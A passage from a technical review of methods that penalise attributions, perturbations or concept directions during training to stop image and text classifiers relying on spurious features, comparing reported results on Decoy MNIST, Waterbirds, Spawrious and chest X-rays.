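These results are good reasons not to judge a finished model by its attribution map, but an attribution that cannot tell two finished models apart may still push a model in a useful direction during training. In diagnosis, the attribution has to distinguish a fixed model from other possible models, whereas a training penalty changes the model over thousands of examples while it is also learning the task. The gradient penalty restored normal accuracy on Decoy MNIST even though, in principle, it can miss a saturated dependence.

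Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, offer a theory of why this can work. They treat the desired attribution as a constraint that shrinks the set of models available to training, so that fewer labeled examples are enough to find a good one. If a model satisfies the constraint on k random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average violation on new examples is at most

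2R + √(ln(4/δ) / 2k)

where R measures how flexible the constraint violations are across the set of models. For δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.33 with 20 examples and 0.05 with 1,000.

The guarantee covers the attribution on new examples from the same distribution, not the model's reliance. The steep sigmoid would satisfy a gradient constraint on new examples as easily as on old ones, because s would still be 0 or 1. In practice, even the attribution can violate the constraint on new data. In a synthetic test with 20 annotated examples, Pukdee and colleagues found that two-layer networks trained with a simple penalty did not satisfy it well. A method that alternated between fitting the labels and moving the model toward the constraint did better.

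Because training changes the model, it can also lower the attribution score without reducing the model's reliance on the feature. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, modified trained models so that many popular attribution methods no longer revealed their discriminatory use of a sensitive feature, with little change in accuracy. This was an attack, but it shows that models with low attribution and high reliance exist close to ordinary trained models, and a penalty on attribution does not keep training away from them.

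So an unreliable attribution can still be a useful training signal if training can remove the dependence on the spurious feature more easily than it can flatten the function at the training examples. Two proposed repairs are meant to make this flattening harder.

### Training on perturbed inputs

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, replace the attribution with a direct test of the model's predictions. If the mask marks part of an image as irrelevant, then changing that part should not change the answer. For each example, they minimize

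ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y)

where ℓ is the classification loss, f the model, x the input, y its label and m the mask. The maximum is over all perturbations ε whose entries lie between −κ and κ. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so only the marked parts of the input change. The weight α sets how much the worst perturbation counts.

In the sigmoid example, a perturbation of up to 1 can take s from 1 to 0, which reveals the output's full dependence on s. But with κ = 0.3, s can only fall from 1 to 0.7, which lowers the sigmoid from 1.00 to 0.98. The method therefore assumes that the designer knows roughly how much the spurious feature can change.

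Heo and colleagues also explain why a penalty on gradients at the training points needs strong smoothing, which favors functions that vary gently. Weight decay usually supplies this smoothing. They analyze a Gaussian process, a statistical model of random curves, with one core feature and one shortcut. Let r be the average roughness of the curves. Even if the gradient with respect to the shortcut is zero at every training point, moving the shortcut by δ changes the output by at least an amount proportional to δ × r. Lowering r is the only way to reduce this minimum for a given δ, but it also makes the function respond less to the core feature.

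With training on perturbations, the change in output is instead at most 2C · r · δₘₐₓ · fₘₐₓ, where δₘₐₓ is the largest possible change in the shortcut and fₘₐₓ is the largest output. C is the greatest distance, along the shortcut, from any possible input to one that the model handles well. Better training on perturbations reduces C, which lowers the bound without any change to r.

A small network showed the same pattern on two-dimensional data. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the shortcut at the training points, but it curved between those points. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary, while training on perturbations made it nearly straight without any weight decay.

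Finding the worst perturbation exactly is usually impossible, so Heo and colleagues approximate it. One version searches for a bad perturbation by following gradients. Another uses interval bounds: it passes the full range of allowed inputs through the network and computes limits that the outputs cannot exceed. They compared the methods by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of examples that the model serves worst:

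| Training method | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Perturbation search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search + gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| Bounds + gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The decoy digit task here is harder than the original Decoy MNIST because the decoy fills half the image and randomly swaps sides with the digit. In the plant leaf task, the shortcut is the background, and the test images had a uniform background, so any method that made the model ignore the background was likely to do well.

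On the decoy digits, neither the gradient penalty nor interval bounds worked well alone, but the combination was excellent. The gradients help explain why. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was tiny (0.0023) but still 26% as large as the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had flattened the model's response to both. With interval bounds, the gradient on the decoy was much larger (6.7) but only 5% as large as the gradient on the digit. A small gradient on the masked region is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the gradient elsewhere. A related problem appeared on the skin photographs, where the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign images without patches from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%.

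Perturbations are less effective when the irrelevant region is large. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with D irrelevant features that each equal the label and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. When the perturbations are random, training gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature and 0.02 for 400. Searching for the worst perturbation is meant to do better, but the search also becomes harder as the number of irrelevant features grows. Interval bounds work poorly for networks with more than a few layers.

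### Penalizing the largest gradient nearby

The second repair keeps the gradient but measures it over a neighborhood. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* calls its method R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons." For each example, the loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where the maximum is over perturbations ξ of size at most ε. The double bars give the overall size of the masked gradient. Instead of penalizing that gradient at the training example, the loss penalizes the largest one that can occur when the masked features move a little.

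For the steep sigmoid, a neighborhood of radius 0.5 around either data point includes s = 0.5, so the gradient in the penalty rises from 0.0009 to 5. With a radius of 0.1, it would rise to only 0.007. The choice of radius therefore matters here, just as the choice of κ does for perturbations.

A low penalty does limit reliance if the radius is right. When the masked gradient is at most g throughout the neighborhood, the mean value theorem implies that moving the masked features by up to ε changes the output by at most gε. The paper states a looser bound, gε(1 + ε/2), and its proof assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits how fast the gradient can change. That assumption is false in general, but the mean value argument doesn't need it.

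The maximum is again too hard to compute exactly, so the three methods offered approximate it with random sampling, a search that follows gradients, or interval bounds. Their formulas measure how much the gradient changes within the neighborhood, rather than how large it gets. Taken literally, they would not penalize a dependence that is equally steep everywhere, such as the linear two-feature model's reliance on s, although the loss itself would.

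In the experiments, R4 usually improved worst-group accuracy:

| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy skin images | Film reviews | Skin lesions | Plant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22% | 48% | 0% | 52% | 53% |
| Gradient penalty | 85% | 68% | 65% | 63% | 65% |
| Interval bounds on predictions + gradient penalty | 88% | 70% | – | 71% | 76% |
| R4, sampling | 89% | 69% | 74% | 78% | 66% |
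| R4, search | 90% | 70% | 83% | 67% | 79% |
| R4, interval bounds | 95% | 78% | – | 72% | 82% |

The interval-bound version was best on three of the four image datasets, but some of these differences are uncertain. On the plant leaves, for example, the standard deviation between runs was 21 percentage points for the gradient penalty and 29 for R4 with sampling. The interval-bound version's accuracy also fell quickly when the researchers added or removed network layers without retuning it.

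A further test supports the argument about smoothing. The researchers reduced the share of training images with masks while leaving weight decay unchanged. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of the older methods hardly moved, but it fell quickly when they changed the weight decay. Much of the benefit credited to those penalties may therefore come from weight decay. R4 with interval bounds used no weight decay on this dataset and kept its accuracy until no masks remained.

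R4 still depends on accurate masks. Masks that were too large did the most damage, because they also suppressed the core feature, while masks that were slightly too small had little effect. This suggests drawing masks tightly when the edge of a spurious feature is unclear.

Words raise another difficulty because there is nothing halfway between two words. In the film reviews, every positive training review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah." To create a neighborhood, R4 swapped such words for others from a list of known spurious words and measured the gradient after each swap. The designer must therefore supply realistic alternatives in advance. The same list could also be used to compare the model's outputs before and after each swap, which would measure reliance directly without a gradient.

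## What image benchmarks show about behavior under shift

Researchers can directly test whether a penalty has changed a model's behavior by breaking the spurious correlation and measuring accuracy. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) ran this test on three kinds of shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. The penalties they tested moved the models' attributions toward the right part of the image, but accuracy hardly improved.

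The images show an item of clothing, such as a shirt or a boot, pasted at a random place on a photograph of something else, such as a ship or a frog. The network has to classify the clothing as one of ten kinds. The shortcut to the right class is a colored square in the upper-left corner in one version of the data, the subject of the background photograph in another, and a color tint over the whole image in a third. The shortcut agreed with the label in about 50, 80 or 95% of the 20,000 training images, but in only 10% of the shifted test images, which is chance for ten classes. Ordinary networks clearly learned the shortcuts, since the more reliable a shortcut was in training, the lower their accuracy was on the shifted images.

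Dembinsky and colleagues compared four additions to the training loss, all using the same masks of the clothing:

- *Invariance* penalizes the share of the input gradient that falls outside the item.
- *Alignment* penalizes any mismatch between the gradient map and the item's mask.
- *Sufficiency* makes a copy of each image that keeps only the item, on a neutral background, and trains the network to classify the copy as well as the original.
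- *Uncertainty* hides the item and trains the network to give every class the same probability.

Invariance and Alignment, the two attribution penalties, raised the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the shifted images by at most 1.6 points on average. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but changed the attributions less, and Uncertainty rarely helped. These figures may overstate the benefit of all four methods, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's weight using accuracy on the shifted test images. The gains were clearest where the shortcut was most reliable in training, since ordinary networks made few shortcut errors elsewhere.

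The attributions may have improved so much more than the accuracy because a network can lower the penalty without relying less on the shortcut. Invariance penalizes the shortcut's share of the gradients, so shrinking all the gradients together does not help. But the network can lower that share by responding more steeply to the clothing, or by flattening its response to the shortcut around the training images, as in the sigmoid example.

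Other attribution methods offer some evidence that this happened. The improvement carried over well to methods that also use gradients, such as Integrated Gradients, but it was weaker and less consistent for methods that hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. If the networks had stopped relying on the shortcut, hiding it should have changed the output less, and the maps from these methods should have improved too.

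### Testing with only the object or only the shortcut

Accuracy on shifted images does not directly show which evidence a network uses, so Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images that contained only one kind of evidence. The foreground-only images showed the clothing on a neutral background. Each shortcut-only image showed just the colored square, the tint or the background photograph. In the background photographs, the researchers filled the space where the item had been so that its outline would not reveal the class.

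The shortcut always indicated the right class in these images, so a network that relied on it completely could score 100%, while one that ignored it would score about 10%. Foreground-only accuracy minus shortcut-only accuracy measures which evidence the network relies on more. Both accuracies matter, because the difference can grow even when both fall. Uncertainty, for example, sometimes lowered shortcut-only accuracy but often lowered foreground-only accuracy as well.

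Ordinary networks did better with the colored square alone than with the clothing alone at all three strengths. With backgrounds and tints, they relied more on the shortcut than on the clothing only when the shortcut was highly reliable. Sufficiency shifted networks toward the clothing most dependably, mainly for squares and highly reliable backgrounds. The attribution penalties sometimes helped, but their effect was smaller and less predictable. Sufficiency has an advantage in the foreground-only test because it trains networks on the same kind of image. Its lower shortcut-only accuracy and better results on shifted images are stronger evidence that it changed what the network relied on.

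None of the methods worked as well against the tint. A tint covers the clothing too, so a copy that keeps only the clothing still contains the shortcut. The attribution penalties have the same problem as on ColorMNIST, because part of the tint lies inside the mask. A designer who knows about the tint could instead vary it at random in the training images, which would need no mask.

Dembinsky and colleagues also checked whether the attribution maps accurately described the networks. They removed pixels in the order of importance given by each map and recorded how soon the prediction changed. An ordinary network's map could do well on this test by correctly highlighting the colored square. With the most reliable square, combining all four additions improved accuracy on shifted images, reduced reliance on the square and moved the maps toward the clothing. But the maps became worse at identifying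 the pixels that affected the prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues think that training changed the maps more than it changed the behavior. Someone who judged this network by its maps would overestimate how much it had improved.

### Chest X-rays

Viviano and colleagues had found a similar mismatch earlier, using real medical images. In one task, a network had to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from a Spanish and an American collection. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection and 90% of those without it came from the other. The test images reversed this. Networks often gave weight to the patient's shoulders when the disease correlated with the collection, so the mask was a circle that excluded the image's edges.

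In the other task, the network had to detect pneumonia, which was correlated with whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The table gives averages over ten training runs. "Overlap" measures how well the input-gradient map agrees with the mask, from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Imaging site: test AUC | Imaging site: overlap | Camera view: test AUC | Camera view: overlap |
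|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

When disease was correlated with imaging site, GradMask and ActDiff improved both accuracy and attribution. But the accuracy gains were small, given that the baseline varied by 0.05 between runs and a network trained without the site correlation reached 0.93. Training only on images with the pixels outside the circle shuffled worked best, though it slightly lowered the overlap. Ross and colleagues' penalty reduced accuracy.

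The mismatch was larger when disease was tied to camera view. ActDiff had the highest accuracy but slightly less overlap than the network with no penalty. GradMask had the most overlap, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. The unpenalized network's AUC was 0.20, far worse than guessing, so GradMask apparently removed much of the view's misleading influence without teaching the network to recognize pneumonia.

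Viviano and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak link between attribution and accuracy. First, a filter learned from shapes inside the mask can also respond to similar shapes outside it, which could be why the networks trained on masked images still gave weight to the shoulders. Second, the confounding feature may lie partly inside the mask. In the camera-view data, the average X-rays of sick and healthy patients differed in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso, so no box around the lungs could remove the shortcut. On the synthetic images of crosses and boxes, where the shortcut had a separate location, better attribution did accompany better accuracy.

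### Penalties with larger gains

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, report a more favorable result with a penalty that needs no masks. They train two classifiers together, one to name the object and one to name the spurious feature, such as the background. For each image, they compute one Grad-CAM map per classifier. A Grad-CAM map is a coarse heat map of the areas in a late layer that support a given output. The penalty grows with the similarity of the two maps, so it pushes the object classifier to use areas that the background classifier does not. The designer has to label the background of every training image but doesn't have to mark where it is.

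The hardest test of eX2L was a task from Spawrious, a set of AI-generated photographs of four dog breeds. In training, two breeds appear only on one pair of backgrounds and the other two only on another pair. The test images swap the two pairs of backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 54.9% with ordinary training and 66.3% with eX2L. GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, reached 54.4%. DANN, which trains a network's features so that a second classifier cannot tell which set of conditions an image came from, reached 55.4%.

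The size of this gain is uncertain. It is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, and it depends on how one measures the similarity of the maps. The average absolute difference gave 66.3%, but two other measures gave 46.1% and 38.0%, well below ordinary training. When Medina and colleagues used a larger, more modern network, eX2L's lead over ordinary training grew to 16.0 points, but its lead over GroupDRO shrank from 11.9 to 2.8. GroupDRO also did better on an easier Spawrious task (90.3% against 88.1%). The two methods tied at 84.1% on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognize blond hair and gender was the confounder. Hair color and gender partly involve the same area of the picture, so it is hard to keep the two maps apart.

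Some of eX2L's success on other datasets came from balanced sampling, in which each combination of class and background appears equally often in training. In an initial test on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, worst-group accuracy on validation images was 85.7% with balanced sampling and 53.4% without it. Balancing requires at least a few counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land, so it cannot explain the gain on the hard Spawrious task, which has none.

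Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, found that a penalty beat foreground-only training, the reverse of what Dembinsky and colleagues found. Their networks divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid in the last convolutional layer and add up a contribution from each cell to get the score for each class. The contributions are therefore exact at that layer, unlike estimates from the input gradient. Their loss uses each cell's contribution to the difference between the correct class's score and every other class's score. In ordinary training, a background cell lowers the loss if it favors the correct class, but in theirs, any contribution from a background cell raises the loss, whichever class it favors.

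One experiment used a version of Waterbirds in which every training image shows the bird against its usual habitat. On test images with the wrong background, accuracy was 41.7% with ordinary training, 61.7% with foreground-only training and 73.3% with the penalty. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, the differences were much smaller, with accuracies of 74.8%, 72.9% and 75.8% in the same order.

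The two experiments used foreground-only images differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Sufficiency trains on both the full image and the foreground-only copy. The version in Setpal and Liu's comparison trains only on images without backgrounds, so the network is not given a full image until testing. On the birds, its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.2% even when the backgrounds matched.

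Setpal and Liu's attributions were also exact only for the last layer. The penalty reduced the background's share of the measured contributions from 46% to 13%, but accuracy was still 21 points lower on images with the wrong background than on images with the right one. Each cell in the last layer draws on a wide area of the image, so the cell covering the bird can also carry information about the water around it. The method does not extend naturally to transformers, which mix information from different parts of the image even more thoroughly.

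### Changing the training images instead

If the designer has masks, the most obvious competitor to an attribution penalty is to use them to make new training images. A neutral background removes the shortcut from the copy, but putting each object on many different backgrounds also creates the counterexamples that the original data lack. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automate this in three steps:

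1. They mark the object on a coarse grid in a few hundred images and train a small network to mark it in the rest.
2. They cut out the objects and fill the holes with a generative model, which gives a set of complete backgrounds.
3. They paste each object onto randomly chosen backgrounds and train the classifier on the results.

The filling that replaces the cut-out object does not have to be realistic. Using the average color of the image instead of a generative model lowered accuracy by only a few points. Cutting out the object too tightly lowered it much more, because parts of the object stayed in the background. Cutting out a little background along with the object was almost harmless.

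Three of these experiments included the hard Spawrious task:

| Experiment | Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medina and colleagues | Ordinary | 77.4% | 54.9% |
| Medina and colleagues | eX2L | 82.2% | 66.3% |
| Setpal and Liu | Ordinary | 81.5% | – |
| Setpal and Liu | Foreground only | 78.5% | – |
| Setpal and Liu | Penalty on background cells | 87.5% | – |
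| Roder and Schweighofer | Ordinary | 74.9% | 51.3% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | Altered images, full masks | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | Background swapping | 85.7% | 64.3% |

The method with full masks is an older one by Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues. It trains the network to be more confident on images with a replaced background and less confident on images with a replaced object.

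Ordinary training gave different results in the three experiments, so comparing each method with its own baseline is safer. The two penalties raised average accuracy by 4.9 and 6.0 points, and the two methods that altered the images raised it by 10.8. eX2L raised worst-group accuracy by 11.4 points, background swapping by 13.0 and the older method by 15.4. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they give no reason to prefer a penalty when a designer can separate the object from the background.

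All of these classifiers were also fairly small. CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.9% on the same task without training on it. Roder and Schweighofer suggest this is because CLIP's training data contained many pictures of dogs. CLIP scored only 31.5% on Waterbirds.

Attributions can also help choose which images to make. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, find the regions that a model depends on most, hide them and train the model to recognize the object from what remains. They report gains on several variants of ImageNet, including 18.0 points on one made up of drawings and other renditions. They aim to make the model use more of the evidence in an image, so no one has to name a spurious feature. However, the method also doesn't prevent the model from using one.

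### Scoring, tuning and losses without a shift

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from whether researchers report overall or worst-group accuracy. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues applied a penalty to the version of Waterbirds without counterexamples, using boxes around the birds in 1% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose by 12.7 points, from 43.4 to 56.1%, but overall accuracy rose by only 2.5, from 68.7 to 71.2%. The 1.6 points that Dembinsky and colleagues found refer to overall accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with eX2L's gain in worst-group accuracy.

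The results also depend on the data used for tuning. Viviano and colleagues chose their settings, and when to stop training, using validation images with the same reversed correlation as the test images. Dembinsky and colleagues used the shifted test images themselves. These choices make the comparison between methods fair, since each method gets a good setting, but they rely on counterexamples that a designer may not have. Setpal and Liu avoid part of this problem because their loss has no separate penalty weight to choose. Roder and Schweighofer decided when to stop training by ordinary validation accuracy, without using information about the background.

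Many of these methods also lower accuracy when there is no shift. Some of this loss is intended, because a shortcut helps as long as the correlation holds. Setpal and Liu's penalty, for example, reduced accuracy on birds in their usual habitat from 98.7 to 94.4%. But some methods also made the task itself harder to learn, lowering performance even when there was no planted shortcut to give up. When Viviano and colleagues removed the correlation between disease and imaging site from both the training and test data, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 and ActDiff only 0.63. On pneumonia without the camera-view correlation, ordinary training reached 0.76, ActDiff 0.60, and training on masked images 0.50, which is chance. GradMask and the penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered AUC by at most 0.01 in either task, but they had also done less to correct the camera-view shortcut.

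A designer who can measure accuracy only on data like the training data will therefore see at best a small loss, whether or not the penalty has worked. The attributions may still look much better. On ordinary photographs, Rao and colleagues needed only 25 annotated images to raise the share of attribution inside the annotated boxes by up to 23 points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3 points.

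## Penalizing reliance on concepts inside the network

A mask cannot isolate a spurious feature that doesn't occupy a separate region of the input, such as a tint or a writing style. A designer can instead look for the feature inside the network. If water backgrounds tend to shift a layer's activations in a particular direction, a penalty can discourage the later layers from responding to shifts in that direction. The designer needs some examples with and without water, but doesn't have to mark where the water is.

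Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, compared this kind of penalty with the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. They added a shortcut to one class in each of three image datasets. A fourth dataset, of celebrity portraits, already had one, because people with visible collars were rarely blond. Two of the added shortcuts were not confined to one part of the image. One was extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, from which the network had to estimate the child's age. The other was a message hidden in the lowest-order bits of pixel values in skin photographs, where people can hardly see it. The table gives the accuracy of one network, VGG-16, on test images that all contained the shortcut.

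| Shortcut | Has a location? | No penalty | Input-gradient penalty | Concept penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of hand X-rays | No | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
| Hidden message in skin photographs | No | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp on ImageNet photographs | Yes | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| Collar in celebrity portraits | Yes | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

For the hand X-rays, the mask had to cover the whole image, so the input penalty discouraged reliance on the bones as much as on the brightness. It had no effect, while the concept penalty brought accuracy on brightened X-rays to within about a point of accuracy on normal ones. The concept penalty also did better on the two shortcuts that a mask can mark. It made training about 20% slower, compared with 73% for the input penalty, because it needs gradients only for the layers above the concept. The ranking was the same on two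 other architectures, though accuracy sometimes fell when the shortcut was absent. On normal skin photographs, for example, one network's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.7%.

Dreyer and colleagues froze the network up to the layer where they measured the concept, so that the concept's direction could not change during training. Fel and colleagues also trained networks without freezing any layers, and they offered several ways to measure the response.

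### From examples to a penalty

The method of Fel and colleagues has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and divide the network there. The part below is the encoder, which turns an input into a list of activations, z. The part above is the readout, which turns z into a score, s(z), for example for "waterbird."
2. Collect examples with the concept and examples without it, and run them through the encoder.
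3. Subtract the average activations of the examples without the concept from those of the examples with it. Scale the result to length 1. This is the concept direction, v.
4. For each training example, compute an attribution, ν(z, v), that measures how the readout responds along v.
5. Square the attributions, average them over the examples, and add the result to the training loss.

The full loss is therefore

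R + λ · average of ν(z, v)²

where R is the loss on the task itself and λ is again the penalty's weight.

The attribution formulas use the inner product ⟨p, q⟩, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in p and q. An example's concept coordinate, a = ⟨z, v⟩, measures how far its activations lie along the concept direction. The last column of the table applies to a linear readout, s(z) = ⟨w, z⟩ + b, whose weight along the concept direction is c = ⟨w, v⟩.

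| Attribution | Formula | Value for a linear readout |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ⟨∇s(z), v⟩ | c |
| Gradient × input | a · ⟨∇s(z), v⟩ | a · c |
| Deletion | s(z) − s(z − av) | a · c |
| Shuffle | s(z + (a′ − a)v) − s(z) | (a′ − a) · c |

The gradient measures the effect of a tiny step along v, and Dreyer and colleagues used its square as their penalty. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the concept coordinate. Deletion sets the concept coordinate to zero and records how much the score changes. Shuffle replaces the coordinate with that of another example, a′. Fel and colleagues also use Integrated Gradients, random noise along v, and a gradient averaged over noisy copies of z.

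Suppose w = (1, 0.5), b = 0 and v = (0.6, 0.8), so that c = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. An example with z = (2, 1) has a concept coordinate of 2 and a score of 2.5. The gradient attribution is 1, and gradient × input is 2. Deletion changes z to (0.8, −0.6) and the score to 0.5, so the attribution is again 2. If shuffling replaces the concept coordinate with −1 from another example, the score becomes −0.5 and the attribution is −3.

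For a linear readout, each of these attributions is a multiple of c. After squaring and averaging, the penalty is c² for the gradient, c² times the average of a² for gradient × input and deletion, and c² times twice the variance of a for shuffle. These multipliers are all positive if the concept coordinate a varies between examples, so each penalty is zero exactly when c is zero, meaning the readout has no weight along the concept direction. The readout can still use units that respond to the concept. For example, a readout with w = (4, −3) uses both entries of z, but c = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

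Fel and colleagues prove that, as in the two-feature model, the penalty decides between solutions that do equally well on the task. If some readout with c = 0 does as well on the task as any other readout, then for any positive λ only such readouts minimize the penalized loss. The attributions differ only in scale, which adjusting λ offsets. The proof assumes the encoder and the direction stay fixed.

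Penalizing the gradient of the score rather than the gradient of the loss also matters. With squared error, the gradient of the loss along v is the prediction error times c, so a penalty on it would vanish for any model that fits the training data perfectly, including one that relies only on the concept.

The attributions can disagree when the readout is nonlinear. Suppose the score contains the steep sigmoid from the watermark example, applied to a concept coordinate that is always 0 or 1. The gradient along v would be tiny at both values, so gradient × input would be tiny too. Deletion would measure the full change in score for examples at 1 and no change for examples at 0. Shuffle would measure the full change whenever the swap changed the coordinate. Under perfect confounding, shuffle also creates combinations that the training images lack, such as a waterbird's activations with the concept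 coordinate of a land background.

### Limiting the penalty to some classes or contexts

A feature can be spurious for one class and useful for another. In the ImageNet experiment by Dreyer and colleagues, the timestamp was a shortcut for the class "tench," a kind of fish, but similar digits are good evidence of a digital clock. The researchers therefore penalized reliance on the timestamp only in the score for "tench." The network kept its accuracy on the classes that depend on similar features, whereas removing the timestamp direction for all classes lowered that accuracy.

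Fel and colleagues apply each penalty term only when the network's activations indicate a chosen context. The contexts and features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents activations as combinations of a few learned features. In one test, they trained a readout to recognize golf balls by the tee when a tee was visible, and otherwise by the ball. On images with a tee, hiding the tee lowered the score by about 27%, and hiding the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a readout trained to rely on the ball, hiding the ball lowered the score by about 50%, and hiding the tee did not lower it. Each demonstration covers a single class, but no one had to annotate the training images with the rule.

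### Waterbirds without counterexamples

For their main test on images, Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which all 2,066 training birds appear on their matching backgrounds. The test set shows each of 256 other birds on both land and water. The encoder was DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta had pretrained on unlabeled images.

To estimate the concept direction, they used 64 birds, each shown once on land and once on water. The direction is the average difference between the water and land activations, scaled to length 1. They didn't need to know which of the 64 were waterbirds. When they also trained the encoder, they recomputed the direction every 100 training steps, because training can otherwise move the encoding of the background to a direction that the penalty doesn't cover.

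The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. The ranges and lower limits cover the different attributions.

| Part of the network trained | Layer with the penalty | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout only | Last | Above 95% |
| Nonlinear readout only | Last | Above 94% |
| Whole network | Last | 93–97.7% |
| Whole network | Block 9, a middle layer | 85.9–93.8% |

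Ordinary training of the whole network gave a score of 51.6%. A classifier that used only the background would misclassify every bird on the wrong background and score 0%, so this network had learned something about the birds but still relied heavily on the background. The penalties at the last layer brought the score to about the level of training on balanced data.

These scores are far higher than Rao and colleagues or Setpal and Liu got from mask-based penalties on similar data. But the earlier experiments used different networks and training data, and DINOv2 probably makes the problem much easier. Its pretrained activations already contain enough information about the birds for a linear readout to exceed 95%, so the penalty only has to make the readout use that information.

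The penalties did less well at block 9, possibly because several more blocks process the activations before the network produces a score. The response to the background can then be strongly nonlinear, and a gradient measures only its local slope. Gradient × input was the weakest there, at 85.9%, and shuffle was the best, at 93.8%. Shuffle makes changes as large as those between real images, which would explain why it did better. Another possibility is that a single direction describes the background less completely in the middle of the network.

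### A good detector can be a poor direction to penalize

When Fel and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, the results depended heavily on the choice of direction and little on the choice of attribution. They compared the difference of means with the direction found by a probe, a small classifier trained to read the concept from the network's activations. They estimated both directions from the same balanced set of images and penalized both with gradient × input at the same strength. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the probe.

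The reason is that a probe looks for the easiest way to detect a concept, which may not be the way the activations change when the concept changes. Suppose one unit responds to both water and bright light, while a second unit responds only to bright light:

z = (water + light, light)

The best way to detect water is to subtract the second unit from the first, so a probe learns the direction (1, −1). Adding water to a picture changes only the first unit, which moves the activations along (1, 0). If a readout has weights (1, 1), a penalty along the probe's direction would be zero, because 1 − 1 = 0, even though the score rises by 1 when water appears. A penalty along (1, 0) would push the first weight to zero and remove the reliance. The difference of means gives (1, 0) as long as the pictures with and without water are equally bright on average.

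Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this distinction on real networks in *Navigating Neural Space*. They made pairs of images that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp, and recorded how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16, on three datasets, the probe separated images with and without the concept better than a direction they call the pattern, which for yes-or-no labels is the difference of means. But the pattern matched the actual change in activations more closely.

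Pahde and colleagues also show that a probe's direction depends on the scale of each unit. Suppose the concept shifts one unit's values. Multiplying those values by 1,000 makes the shift 1,000 times larger, but the probe then needs a much smaller weight on that unit to detect the concept, so its direction turns away from the shift.

In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments with VGG-16, their version of the difference of means had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the average change in activations (1 means the same direction), while probes and other regression methods stayed below 0.6. Penalties along the better-aligned direction gave the highest accuracy on images with the shortcut.

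Fel and colleagues then examined a whole range of directions. For each value of a setting γ, they chose the direction that maximizes

R² · V^γ

where R² measures how well the position along the direction predicts the concept, and V is the variance of the activations along it. At γ = 0, only prediction counts, and the result is a least-squares probe. At γ = 1, the result is the difference of means. At very large γ, it is the direction in which the activations vary most, whatever the cause. Worst-group accuracy was only 61 to 63% at γ = 0. It rose quickly, stayed roughly level between 1 and 2, and then fell. The difference of means therefore doesn't have to be exactly right, but a direction chosen only for detection can leave most of the shortcut in place.

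### Why the examples have to be balanced

The difference of means can also capture more than the intended concept, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two groups of examples. Suppose the designer estimated the background direction from the confounded training images. Every image with water also shows a waterbird, so the difference would mix the water with the bird. The penalty would then work against the task, because a linear readout with no weight along that direction would give landbirds and waterbirds the same average score.

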